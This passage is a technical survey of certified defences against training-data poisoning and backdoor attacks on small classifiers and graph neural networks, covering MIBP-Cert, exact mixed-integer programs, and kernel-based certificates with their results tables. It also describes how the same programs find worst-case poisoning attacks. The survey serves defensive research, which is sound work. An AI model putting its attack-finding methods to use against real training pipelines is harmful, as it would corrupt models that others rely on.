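If both attackers change only inputs, we can compare them roughly by total movement, because a small change to an example affects the average gradient roughly in proportion to its size. In a batch of 10,000 images, moving every image by 0.0001 and moving 50 images by 0.02 both give a total of 1 per pixel. By this measure, an ε of 0.0001 on every image is less trivial than its size suggests. The attacker who moves only 50 images is probably still somewhat stronger, because he can choose the ones to which the model is most sensitive.

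The batch formula of Abstract Gradient Training can also express FullCert's training budget. If n equals the batch size and labels are fixed, every example gets the wide limits of an altered one, so selecting the n worst makes no difference. The *MIBP-Cert* paper compares the two methods on Two-Moons. Their certified accuracies differ by 0.1 points at ε = 0.0001 and 0.001. At ε = 0.01, FullCert has 71.5% and Abstract Gradient Training 69.0%, a gap well within the variation between FullCert's runs.

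## Mixed-integer programs: tighter steps and exact answers

MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% of the test points on Two-Moons at ε = 0.01, compared with about 70% for the two interval methods. Lorenz and colleagues first posted it in December 2024 under the name BiCert and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It replaces interval arithmetic with a solver, which is software that finds the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under a list of constraints. A variable has the same value wherever it occurs in the constraints, so the repeated-variable effect disappears from any part of training that the constraints describe.

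Describing more of the training run in one program gives tighter results but takes the solver longer. MIBP-Cert describes one training step at a time, while a later method by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describes the whole run and the test in a single program. The later method gives exact answers, but so far it has only handled linear models with at most 320 training points.

### A training step written as constraints

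For each step, MIBP-Cert sets up constraints for the training data, the current parameter limits, each layer, the loss, the gradients and the update. It then minimises and maximises each parameter's new value under these constraints, so a network with m parameters requires solving 2m problems per step.

These problems are hard partly because the weights and the inputs are both unknown, so every layer multiplies unknowns together. Constraints with such products are called bilinear. The ReLU adds a second difficulty because it follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so the program gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable that selects the formula. A bilinear problem that also has whole-number variables is a mixed-integer bilinear program, which gives the method its name.

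Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small network that has two inputs, each in [0, 2]. One hidden neuron adds the inputs, the other subtracts the second from the first, and both apply a ReLU. The output is the second neuron minus the first. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons the ranges [0, 4] and [0, 2], which leads to a range of [−4, 2] for the output. But an output of 2 would require inputs that differ by 2 and add up to 0, which is impossible for inputs in [0, 2]. The solver uses the same inputs for both neurons and finds the true range, [−4, 0].

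The difference affects the gradient. MIBP-Cert trains two-class models with the hinge loss, which for this example is max(0, 1 − output). Its slope is −1 when the output is below 1 and 0 when it is above. If the output range is [−4, 0], the slope must be −1, but if the range is [−4, 2], the slope is only known to lie in [−1, 0]. The program can represent the hinge loss exactly because the loss is made of straight pieces. It has to bound curved functions such as the sigmoid with straight lines above and below, which makes the result somewhat looser.

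The update θ − α × gradient is also a constraint, and it uses the same θ that produced the gradient. In the four-point example from the section on Abstract Gradient Training, using the same θ in both places is enough to give the true width after every step (0.25 after 20 steps, instead of 9.3).

After training, MIBP-Cert uses the solver again to check predictions. For each pair of classes, it finds the smallest possible difference between their scores. This is tighter than limiting each score separately, as the retinal-scan certificate did.

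### The box between steps

One could add the constraints for the next step to the same program and continue to the end of training, but Lorenz and colleagues consider this too slow for their method. Instead, after each step they keep only the lower and upper limits of each parameter and start a new program from those limits. This is the only relaxation when the network uses ReLUs and the hinge loss, but it can make the bounds much looser, because separate limits do not capture how the parameters depend on each other.

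A model with three parameters shows the cost. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b with squared loss, let every training point have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1, and let all three parameters start at 0. Their gradients are always the same, so the parameters stay equal. Suppose earlier poison has left their common value u anywhere in [0, 1], and no more poison follows. With a step size of 0.1, the next value is

u − 0.2(3u − 1) = 0.4u + 0.2,

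which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The range has shrunk from a width of 1 to 0.4.

The box contains all combinations of three values between 0 and 1, including unequal ones. From there, the new w₁ is

0.8w₁ − 0.2w₂ − 0.2b + 0.2,

which runs from −0.2 to 1. Although the solver treats the step exactly, the width grows to 1.2. Plain intervals also lose the link between w₁ and its own gradient and give a width of 1.6. After ten such steps, the true width is about 0.0001, the width from solving each step exactly is 6.2, and plain intervals give 110.

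Lorenz and colleagues argue that training remains stable because, for a convex loss, every model in the box moves closer to the optimum. Even if every model does, the smallest box around the new models can be larger than the old one, as it is here. The box would still grow if a slight penalty on large parameters gave this loss the single optimum that the argument assumes. They saw no divergence in their experiments, but the runs were short.

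### Gains over FullCert

The networks in the main comparison have one hidden layer of 20 neurons. In this setting the attacker may change every training input by up to ε per feature, but may not change labels or test inputs.

| Data set | ε | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
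| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

The methods do equally well for very small changes, since there is little looseness to remove, and the gain appears at larger ε. The iris test sets have only 25 flowers, so each of the two gains for three species amounts to a single flower. The tumour results, with 100 test cases, are stronger evidence. On Two-Moons, the FullCert figures come from the earlier paper, which trained on 1,000 points, while MIBP-Cert trained on 100.

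Lorenz and colleagues also report that MIBP-Cert's results varied far less between random seeds than FullCert's, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 11.20 at ε = 0.01. The two numbers are probably in different units. With 200 test points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so a standard deviation of 0.06 points would require almost every run to give the same accuracy. If 0.06 is a fraction, it means 6 points, and MIBP-Cert would still vary less than FullCert at this ε, but slightly more at ε = 0.0001.

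These gains require much more computing time. On Two-Moons, FullCert took 0.014 seconds per pass through the data. MIBP-Cert, using up to 32 processor cores, averaged 19 seconds per pass over the first five passes at ε = 0.0001, more than a thousand times as long. Each batch held all 100 training points, so a pass was a single update, and training typically took five to ten passes.

The time also rises quickly with the size of the network. At ε = 0.01, the first pass took 0.75 seconds for 27 parameters, 4.8 seconds for 102 and 27.7 seconds for 152. The largest of these networks took 37 times as long as the smallest with 5.6 times as many parameters, although Lorenz and colleagues say that training time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters.

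A larger ε makes the search harder too. The solver splits a problem into branches, each of which narrows the possible values of some variables. With 100 points in the batch, it explored 116 branches in the first two steps at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1. Even the larger number is tiny compared with the number of possible combinations, because the solver can discard most of them without checking each one.

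### Answers that must be one of several options

Whole-number variables can also describe data errors that intervals describe poorly. Lorenz and colleagues used answers to 14 multiple-choice questions from a survey of 714 older Americans to predict how often people see a doctor. When someone had not answered a question about mental health, the researchers let the missing answer be any valid option. The program gives each option a variable that is 0 or 1 and requires the variables to add up to 1. Intervals would have allowed all the options at once, or half of each.

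The reported percentages match a test set of 71 people. For 70 of them, no way of filling in the missing mental-health answers in the training data could change the prediction. When missing answers to all 14 questions could take any valid value, 68 predictions were certain to stay the same. In another test, anyone who reported better than the worst level of mental health could really have been one level lower, and 65 predictions remained certain. The model was right for only 40 of the 71 people, so many of the certified predictions were wrong.

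### Which method covers more attacks

The two groups disagree about whose method is more general. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues call the work of Lorenz and colleagues a subset of their own, limited to bounded changes to all training points and to a single training iteration, but MIBP-Cert claims to strictly generalise the threat models of earlier certified training, including Abstract Gradient Training.

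MIBP-Cert defines attacks more broadly than bounded changes to every point. Its definition allows any linear, bilinear, logical or integer constraint on the inputs, the labels and the number of altered points, such as a limit of ten flipped labels. But each training step has its own program, which has no record of the points the attacker altered in earlier batches. According to the paper, the method therefore supports a limit on the number of changes only when every batch contains the whole data set. The definition also fixes the number of training points, so it excludes deletions, which Abstract Gradient Training covers.

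The experiments cover less than the definition. Lorenz and colleagues tested changes to the training inputs, including the survey answers, but not flipped labels or triggers. The description by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues is closer to these experiments in this respect. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues also cite the first version, BiCert, and the later version may have added some of the generality. Their remark about a single training iteration is misleading, because MIBP-Cert certifies runs of many steps and only limits each *program* to one step, as they state more precisely elsewhere in the same paper.

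Lorenz and colleagues describe the first version of Abstract Gradient Training as certifying clean-label poisoning, although Sosnin, Müller and colleagues also certify against changed labels and replaced examples. Neither Abstract Gradient Training nor the method of Lorenz and colleagues is a special case of the other.

### Longer windows and cheaper relaxations

A program can also cover a window of several training steps before the parameters are bounded by a box again. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues tested windows of different lengths on the earlier ten-parameter classifier, which was trained for 14 steps (seven passes in batches of 64). With one flipped label, plain intervals for this classifier had a total width of 339.7.

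They combined the windows with four versions of the constraints. The exact version keeps the products of unknowns and the whole-number variables. The mixed-integer linear version replaces each product by straight-line limits known as McCormick envelopes. For a product c = ab, with a and b both between 0 and 1, these limits are

c ≥ 0, c ≥ a + b − 1, c ≤ a, c ≤ b.

When a = b = 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the limits allow any value from 0 to 0.5. The quadratic version keeps the products but lets each whole-number variable take any value between 0 and 1. An attacker who may flip one label can then flip a hundredth of each of a hundred labels. The linear version relaxes both the products and the whole-number variables.

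The table shows the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets. Plain intervals took 2.2 seconds.

| Steps per program | Linear | Quadratic | Mixed-integer linear | Exact constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
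| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

The top right entry comes from solving each step exactly and keeping only a box between steps, as MIBP-Cert does. Its width of 198.5 is 13 times the width of the exact result for the whole run. Some of this excess arises because the box drops the links between parameters. The rest probably comes from the budget, because a program that covers only one step cannot require the attacker to flip the same label as in the step before.

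Keeping the whole-number variables reduces the width much more than keeping the products does. For the full run, restoring the whole-number variables reduces the linear version's width from 207.7 to 16.6, while restoring only the products reduces it to 201.9 and takes over 200 times as long. However, when the linear version covers all 14 steps, it comes close to the width from solving each step exactly, in about half the time.

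Windows of seven steps gave wider intervals than windows of five, and they took about 20 times as long as a single program covering the full run. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely cause is their limit of one hour per problem, after which the solver returns the best bound it has proved. The full-run program starts from known parameter values, while each window after the first starts from a wide box of possible values, which makes its problems harder. With three-step windows, the mixed-integer linear version even gave tighter intervals than the exact one, which should not happen if the solver finishes every problem.

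To check the exact limits, they also trained the classifier once for each of the 128 possible label flips. For every parameter, at least one flip reached the lower limit and at least one reached the upper limit, so no tighter box exists. In this case, retraining was much easier than solving for 54 minutes. Retraining for every possible flip becomes impractical when the attacker can flip more labels, since there are 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100. It can't cover small changes to inputs, because there are infinitely many.

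Even with the best possible box, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues could not certify some points that no flip affects, because the box contains combinations of parameters that no training run produces. One remedy they describe is to bound weighted sums of the parameters as well, which cuts off some corners of the box. Another is to include the test in the program, which avoids the box.

### The whole run in one program

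Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues take the second route. Their program begins with the attacker's choices. For each training point (x, y), it has a variable x̃ for the poisoned input, a variable ỹ for the poisoned label, and a switch s that is 1 if the attacker alters the point and 0 if not. For a bounded attack with labels 0 and 1, the constraints are

x − εs ≤ x̃ ≤ x + εs,

y(1 − s) ≤ ỹ ≤ y(1 − s) + s,

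Σs ≤ n.

If s = 0, the first two lines force x̃ = x and ỹ = y. If s = 1, the input may move by up to ε, and the label may be 0 or 1. The last line limits the number of altered points to n.

Every batch that contains a given point uses the same x̃, ỹ and s for it. The attacker must therefore choose the poison once, and the budget applies to the whole data set, whereas Abstract Gradient Training applies it to each batch.

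For a ReLU with input u and output z = max(0, u), the program needs limits L and U on u, which it can take from interval arithmetic. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active:

z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u − L(1 − a), z ≤ Ua.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints give z = u. If a = 0, the second and fourth give z = 0. This is called a *big-M* encoding, after the large constants that switch constraints off. The backward pass also uses a as the slope of the ReLU.

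Any valid L and U give the correct answer, but loose ones slow the solver down. While searching, the solver temporarily lets a take values between 0 and 1, which can allow z to exceed the true output. When u = 0, the true output is 0, but L = −1 and U = 2 allow z to reach 0.67, and L = −100 and U = 200 allow it to reach 67. The solver has to split the problem into many more branches to rule out such values.

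The hinge loss works the same way. The program computes r = 1 − (2ỹ − 1)ŷ, where ŷ is the model's score and 2ỹ − 1 turns the labels 0 and 1 into −1 and 1. The loss is max(0, r), which needs another variable h that is 1 when r is positive. Its slope with respect to the score is −(2ỹ − 1)h. Each update is then

new θ = old θ − (α / batch size) × (sum of the gradients in the batch),

with a separate copy of θ for every step. The last copy enters the constraints for the test inputs. Each of those has a variable p that is 1 if the model predicts class 1, and the solver maximises the number of wrong predictions. (Two formulas in the paper appear to be misprints. It gives the slope as −2ỹh, which would be zero for every example labelled 0, and its formula for the test error counts the correct predictions.)

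### Attack and certificate at once

Every set of values that satisfies the constraints describes a poisoned data set within the budget, the training run on it, and the resulting test errors. Each such solution is therefore a working attack, and the worst possible attack is one of them. The best solution found so far gives a lower bound on the most test errors an attacker can cause.

The solver also computes an upper limit on the number of errors any attack in a branch can cause, by relaxing the remaining whole-number variables and products and finding the maximum for this easier problem. If the limit is no higher than the number of errors caused by an attack the solver has already found, it discards the branch. Otherwise, it splits the branch further.

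Suppose that, on 40 test points, the best attack found so far causes 8 errors and the solver has proved that no attack causes more than 12. If the solver stops here, the certified accuracy is 28 out of 40, which is sound but may be too low. If it continues until both numbers reach the same value, say 10, it has found the worst attack and proved that no other attack is worse. The certificate is exact, so the method is complete as well as sound, provided the solver finishes. Another exact method handles label flips, but it works on a kernel approximation of very wide networks.

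Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues speed up the search in two ways. To find better attacks, they swap a few poisoned points for clean ones, retrain many of these variants at once on a graphics processor, and pass any improvement to the solver. To lower the upper limit, they first use the solver to narrow the limits L and U for the test scores. They do this for a single artificial input that may lie anywhere among the test inputs, which takes two extra problems in total. Treating each test input separately would take two extra problems per input, each about as hard as the original.

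When the attacker may replace training points with anything in a bounded region, the program keeps the original points, with their tight limits, and adds n extra points for the attacker to design. The switches determine which original gradients the extra points' gradients replace in each update. This avoids giving every training point limits wide enough for the most extreme replacement.

### Results on three small data sets

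All three experiments used a model with a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour and eight processor threads per problem.

The first data set has 80 training flowers and 20 test flowers from two species of iris, each described by 4 features. Training took four passes in batches of 20, or 16 updates in total, and the attacker could replace 8 flowers. The tighter limits lowered the upper bound faster but did little to help find better attacks. The retraining search found strong attacks quickly, and adding it substantially reduced the time needed to prove the best one optimal.

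The model predicts how far diabetes will progress, using a data set with 320 training patients and 10 features. The attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate, so the model did not converge.

The third data set, Halfmoons, has interlocking half circles like those in Two-Moons, with 100 training points and 40 test points. Polynomial features let the linear model draw a curved boundary. The solver proved which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it ran out of time and gave only an upper limit on the damage.

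For label flips, the mixed-integer program gives exact answers for budgets only slightly larger than brute force can handle. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues note that for budgets of up to about four flips, their retraining search can try every combination and so prove optimality by itself. The program has a clearer advantage when the attacker can move inputs or replace points, because those attacks cannot all be listed.

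Existing relaxation methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all these settings. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute this to their data sets being smaller than those in earlier work, which gives each altered point more influence. Their upper limits are never worse than those of the relaxations, even when the solver runs out of time, because the program starts from the same interval limits and can only improve on them.

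### Backdoors exist only as a formulation

The experiments covered attacks on overall accuracy and attacks that prevent training from converging. The paper only briefly describes how to change the program for targeted attacks and backdoors. For a targeted attack, the solver would maximise the number of chosen test inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a backdoor, each test input would become a variable ranging over its trigger set V(x).

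A backdoor version would compute the joint objective from the retinal scans without the extra freedom that its certificate gives the attacker. One could also add the same unknown δ to every test input, which would give an exact certificate for a trigger that all inputs share. Another constraint could require the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, as a real attacker would want. These changes need no new kinds of constraints, since the program already multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs. But every test input would add more of these products, and the solver already fails to finish some problems without them.

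### Size

The exact program for the ten-parameter classifier needs about a thousand binary variables, one for each of the 128 switches and one for the hinge loss of each of the 64 examples in each of the 14 steps. Finding the limits for all ten parameters took 54 minutes.

The electricity model that Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues certified with plain intervals has one hidden layer of 50 neurons and trains for about 205 steps on 10,000 examples each. An exact program would need a variable for each neuron, on each example, at each step, or about 100 million in total, plus two million switches. At the reported running time per step, plain intervals take less than a minute for the whole run.

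Solving one step at a time would reduce each program to half a million such variables. But the network has about 650 parameters, so each step would require about 1,300 programs, and MIBP-Cert already needed 19 seconds per step for 102 parameters and 100 examples. Replacing the products with linear bounds doesn't make the problem smaller either, because it adds a variable for every weight and example at every step, or more than a billion for the electricity model.

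Lorenz and colleagues suggest computing selected steps exactly and using faster approximations for the rest. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues propose splitting each step by training example, so that many small programs bound the individual gradients in parallel. Neither group has tested its proposal.

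## Very wide networks and graphs: certificates through a kernel

The exact program of Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describes every step of gradient descent, so it grows with the length of training. For very wide networks, one can skip the steps, because training resembles fitting a kernel machine more closely as the layers get wider. A kernel machine is an older kind of model whose final state is the solution of a single convex problem. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this resemblance to derive a certificate and applies it to graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another.

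### Training as a weighted vote

The gradient of a network's output for a given input is a list of how fast the output changes as each parameter increases. The *neural tangent kernel* Qᵢⱼ of two inputs i and j is found by multiplying their gradients entry by entry, adding up the products, and averaging the sum over random starting values of the parameters. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. In the one-parameter model f(x) = θx, the gradient is x, so Qᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ. For the inputs 3 and 2, Qᵢⱼ is 6, and a step on the input 3 that raises θ by 0.1 × 3 raises the output for the input 2 by 0.1 × 6.

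These gradients change during training in an ordinary network, but in a very wide one each parameter moves so little that the kernel hardly changes. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, as a result, an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights in the last layer makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the network's kernel. Gosch and colleagues extended the proof to graph neural networks.

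With labels of −1 and 1, the SVM gives a test input t the score

Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ

and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. Each training example votes for its own label, and the kernel determines how much the vote matters for t. Training only has to find the weights αᵢ, which lie between 0 and a constant C. With 20 training examples there are 20 weights, however many parameters the network has.

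Unlike the earlier certificates, this one is not tied to a random seed, because the kernel is an average over starting values and the optimum does not depend on the order of the data. But it requires this particular loss, and training must reach the optimum.

### From two levels to one

Poisoning is now a problem with two levels. On the outer level, the attacker chooses data to push the score of t as far as possible towards the wrong side of zero. On the inner level, the weights must be optimal for that data. Such problems are hard because checking a single outer choice requires solving the whole inner problem.

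Gosch and colleagues remove the inner level by writing down what an optimal solution looks like. Call yᵢ times the score of training example i its margin. At the optimum, every training example is in one of three states:

- αᵢ = 0, and the margin is at least 1;
- αᵢ lies between 0 and C, and the margin is exactly 1;
- αᵢ = C, and the margin is at most 1.

Because the inner problem is convex, any weights that meet these conditions for all examples are optimal. Even if several sets of weights are optimal, they all give the same predictions, so this replacement is exact.

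The program selects the state of each example with two 0-or-1 variables, using the same big-M encoding that other programs use for the ReLU. In two-level problems, checking that the large constants in this encoding exclude no true solution can be as hard as solving the problem itself. Here, safe constants follow directly from the limits on the weights and kernel entries.

For 20 training examples, the program needs 40 binary variables, regardless of the network's depth or the length of training. The exact program for the ten-parameter classifier needed about a thousand binary variables.

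### Where completeness is lost

If the attacker can change training inputs, the kernel entries are unknown too. They multiply the unknown weights, and a linear program can't contain such products. Gosch and colleagues first compute a lower limit Qᴸ and an upper limit Qᵁ for each entry. They then replace every product αⱼQᵢⱼ by a new variable Zᵢⱼ with

αⱼQᵢⱼᴸ ≤ Zᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼQᵢⱼᵁ.

All conditions are now linear except that some variables must be binary, so this is a mixed-integer linear program. If the lowest possible score for t is still positive, no permitted poisoning changes the prediction.

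For a single product, the new limits are exact, because every Z between them corresponds to a permitted kernel entry. The relaxation is loose because it ignores how the entries depend on each other. Suppose f(x) = θx, with C = 2 and a single training example x = 1 with label 1, and the attacker can move x by up to 0.2. The optimality conditions put the margin at exactly 1, so αx² = 1. A test input at 1 then gets the score αx = 1/x, which is at least 0.83. But the program only constrains x² to [0.64, 1.44] and x to [0.8, 1.2], separately. It can therefore multiply the smallest possible weight, 1/1.44 = 0.69, by the smallest test entry, 0.8, to get a score of 0.56, even though that weight requires x = 1.2 and that test entry requires x = 0.8.

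This is the repeated-variable effect again, though here it occurs once instead of at every training step. The program even allows Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ to differ, although they are always equal in a real kernel.

The limits on individual entries can also be loose. Gosch and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach the limits exactly on some data sets when the network has no ReLUs, but the limits cannot be tight for networks with ReLUs.

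### Why neighbours matter

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In Cora-ML, one of the test sets, the nodes are papers, and each has 384 features computed from its abstract. The task is to predict each paper's topic when only a few papers have labels.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages each node's features with those of its neighbours before each layer, so a poisoned node affects nodes that the attacker never touches. Suppose paper B is linked to papers A and C, which are not linked to each other. If the attacker raises a feature of A by 0.3, the first round of averaging raises it by 0.15 for A and 0.1 for B. The second round raises it by 0.05 for C.

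The unlabelled nodes are part of the graph during training, and the network averages their features with those of the labelled nodes. An attacker can therefore poison training without altering any labelled example. The kernel accounts for this because its formula includes the averaging.

Gosch and colleagues let the attacker change each untrusted node's features by at most ε, but not the labels or edges. They mostly measure ε as the largest change to any one feature. The untrusted nodes are either labelled or unlabelled. In the poisoning settings, the attacker changes only these nodes. In the backdoor settings, the test node joins the graph after training, and the attacker may also change its features by up to ε. The trigger set V(x) is then a small region around the test node's true features, as for the retinal scans.

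The defender has to state which nodes are untrusted. In the experiments, these are a random sample of the labelled or unlabelled nodes, so a result for 10% covers only the 10% that was sampled. Under the budgets in earlier sections, the attacker can pick any n points. To cover an attacker who could pick any 10% of the nodes, the defender would have to distrust every node, and Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the bound too pessimistic.

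### Poisoned features

They compared several graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that ignores the edges. Besides the GCN, these include:

- SGC, a GCN without the ReLU;
- APPNP, which first scores each node by itself and then spreads the scores through the graph;
- GIN and GraphSAGE, which add a node's own features to those of its neighbours instead of averaging them all together.

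Two of the graphs have two classes and 20 labelled nodes: a part of Cora-ML with 1,235 papers, and a part of WikiCS with 4,660 nodes and 72,806 edges. The others are the full Cora-ML graph, with seven classes and 140 labelled nodes, and synthetic graphs of 200 nodes.

The program still certified some predictions on both two-class graphs when every labelled node was untrusted. A certificate against arbitrary replacement could not certify any predictions in this setting, since the attacker could replace the entire labelled set. All the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the MLP, both in this setting and with 10% of the labelled nodes untrusted.

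The MLP never uses unlabelled nodes in training, so poisoning them cannot affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. On two-class Cora-ML with 10% of the unlabelled nodes untrusted, nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for ε up to about 0.1. Using the edges therefore raised their accuracy by more than the certified maximum loss from poisoning. With seven classes the guarantees were weaker, and only SGC beat the MLP when 5% of the unlabelled nodes were untrusted. On WikiCS, the graph networks lost their lead beyond a certain ε, although only 2% of the unlabelled nodes were untrusted.

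On the synthetic graphs, extra edges raised the GCN's certified accuracy against small changes and lowered it against larger ones. Presumably, more neighbours dilute a small change but spread a large one to more nodes.

SGC did particularly well, while GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks. This ranking may partly reflect the certificate, since the bounds on the kernel are tighter for SGC than for networks with ReLUs. To see how loose the certificate is, Gosch and colleagues also attacked the SVM by following gradients through its training. The attacks did nearly as much damage as the certificate allowed when ε was small, but clearly less when ε was larger.

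Certifying one node took between a few seconds and a minute on a two-class graph, and up to ten hours with seven classes.

### Triggers at the test node

For a backdoor, the program stays the same except that the kernel entries between the test node and the training nodes get wider limits.

When the poisoned nodes were unlabelled, most graph networks again had clearly higher certified accuracy than the MLP on two-class Cora-ML and the synthetic graphs, and all of them did on WikiCS. The results were similar when the poisoned nodes were labelled. A trigger can lower the MLP's accuracy even if its training data is clean, because the attacker changes the model's input features at test time.

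The graph networks' advantage probably comes from averaging, which weakens the trigger. In the example with three papers, a change of 0.3 to A's own features shrinks to 0.125 after two rounds, while an MLP receives the full 0.3. The comparison with real attacks covers only poisoning, so it is unclear how tight the backdoor results are.

### Exact answers for flipped labels

The kernel depends on the inputs and the edges but not on the labels. If an attacker can only flip labels, every kernel entry is therefore known exactly and doesn't need to be replaced by bounds. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) use this in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* to obtain a certificate that is sound and complete for the SVM.

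Products of unknowns remain, but each of them multiplies a weight by one or two labels, and a label can only be −1 or 1. Linear constraints can describe such a product exactly. For z = αy, they are

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α.

The constraints force z = α when y = 1 and z = −α when y = −1. The product of two continuous unknowns, such as a weight and a kernel entry, cannot be encoded this way. The program has three binary variables per labelled node, one for the node's label and two for its state. If a solution puts the score on the wrong side of zero, the labels in that solution are a working attack.

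On two-class Cora-ML with 20 labels, certified accuracy against an attacker who can flip one label is 79% for APPNP, 53% for GraphSAGE and 23% for the MLP. Citeseer, another citation graph, has six classes with 20 labelled nodes each. A GCN classified 66% of its test nodes correctly, but only 10.7% would stay correct whichever one of the 120 labels was changed. With two changed labels, this share was zero. Removing the ReLU raised the shares to 35.3% for one changed label and 9.3% for two.

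These figures let the attacker choose different labels to flip for each test node. Sabanayagam and colleagues also solve the *collective* problem, in which one set of flipped labels has to serve for all test nodes. The table shows the share of predictions that survive the worst such set on two-class Cora-ML, whether the predictions are right or wrong:

| Network | 1 label of 20 | 2 labels | 4 labels | 6 labels | 10 labels |
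|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 42.8% | 38.8% | 0.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 45.2% | 37.6% | 12.0% |
| GIN | 81.6% | 61.6% | 38.0% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |

The figures are averages over five runs with 50 test nodes each, so differences of a few points between networks mean little.

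With four flipped labels, the node-by-node certificate covers none of the GCN's predictions, while the collective certificate guarantees that 43.6% of them survive. Both are exact, so the gap comes entirely from the node-by-node certificate letting the attacker train a different model for each test input. The retinal-scan certificate does the same, so it may understate overall accuracy by a wide margin. For a targeted attack, however, the node-by-node result is the relevant one, since four flips are enough to change any single prediction the attacker chooses.

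The share of surviving predictions hardly falls between four and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on several graphs but did not establish the cause. One possibility is that the attack needing the fewest flips pushes all predictions towards one class. Predictions already in that class would then survive until the attacker had enough flips to reverse both classes.

The collective program took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues write that trying every combination of label flips is infeasible beyond one or two flips. This seems too pessimistic for 20 labels. There are only 6,196 ways to flip up to four of them and about a million ways to flip any number, and each requires fitting an SVM to 20 examples. The claim is right for Citeseer, where there are more than 50 trillion ways to change six of the 120 labels.

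### Networks of finite width

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues object that the kernel describes a network exactly only at infinite width, so the label certificate may be incomplete for real networks. The mismatch can also make the certificate unsound. Suppose the SVM's worst score for a node is 0.05 and the finite network's score may differ from it by 0.1. Then the attacker cannot change the SVM's prediction but may be able to change the network's. To certify the network, the SVM's worst-case score would have to exceed the difference between the two scores on every data set the attacker could produce.

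In their earlier paper on poisoned features, Gosch and colleagues describe their guarantee as deterministic for the SVM and for infinitely wide networks, but as holding only with high probability for networks that are wide enough. If w is the width of the narrowest layer, the difference between the scores is at most a constant times ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing w from a thousand to a million reduces ln w/√w from 0.22 to 0.014.

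Nobody can turn this into a required width yet, because the constant is unknown. An appendix by Sabanayagam and colleagues derives a bound with a different rate, (ln w)/w, which also grows with R^(3L+1), where L is the depth and R limits how far the parameters move during training. For L = 1, doubling R multiplies that factor by 16. They say the bound is not directly computable and call finding the constants an open question. They also say the certificate becomes incomplete if the network is not wide enough.

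Experiments on finite networks could help, but all the results in both papers are for infinite width. A test would take little compute on the graphs with 20 labels. One could train finite networks of several widths on each of the 211 label sets with at most two flips and count how often a certified prediction changes.

A defender who needs a firm guarantee today can use the SVM itself instead of the network. The certificate holds without an assumption about width, but it is limited to models with few labelled examples because the number of binary variables grows with the number of labelled examples.

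### Poisoned edges

Neither kernel certificate covers attacks that add or remove edges, a case Gosch and colleagues called an open problem in 2024. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers flipped labels, inserted and deleted edges, and combinations of label and edge changes, with node features fixed. For instance, an attacker with a combined budget of five could flip two labels and change three edges. Redirecting an edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

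Majority voting can provide a certificate without a kernel. The method divides the labels or edges among many networks, trains each network separately, and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned label or edge can affect only one network's vote. It works for any width and architecture, but it certifies only the combined vote and does not show how robust a single network would be.

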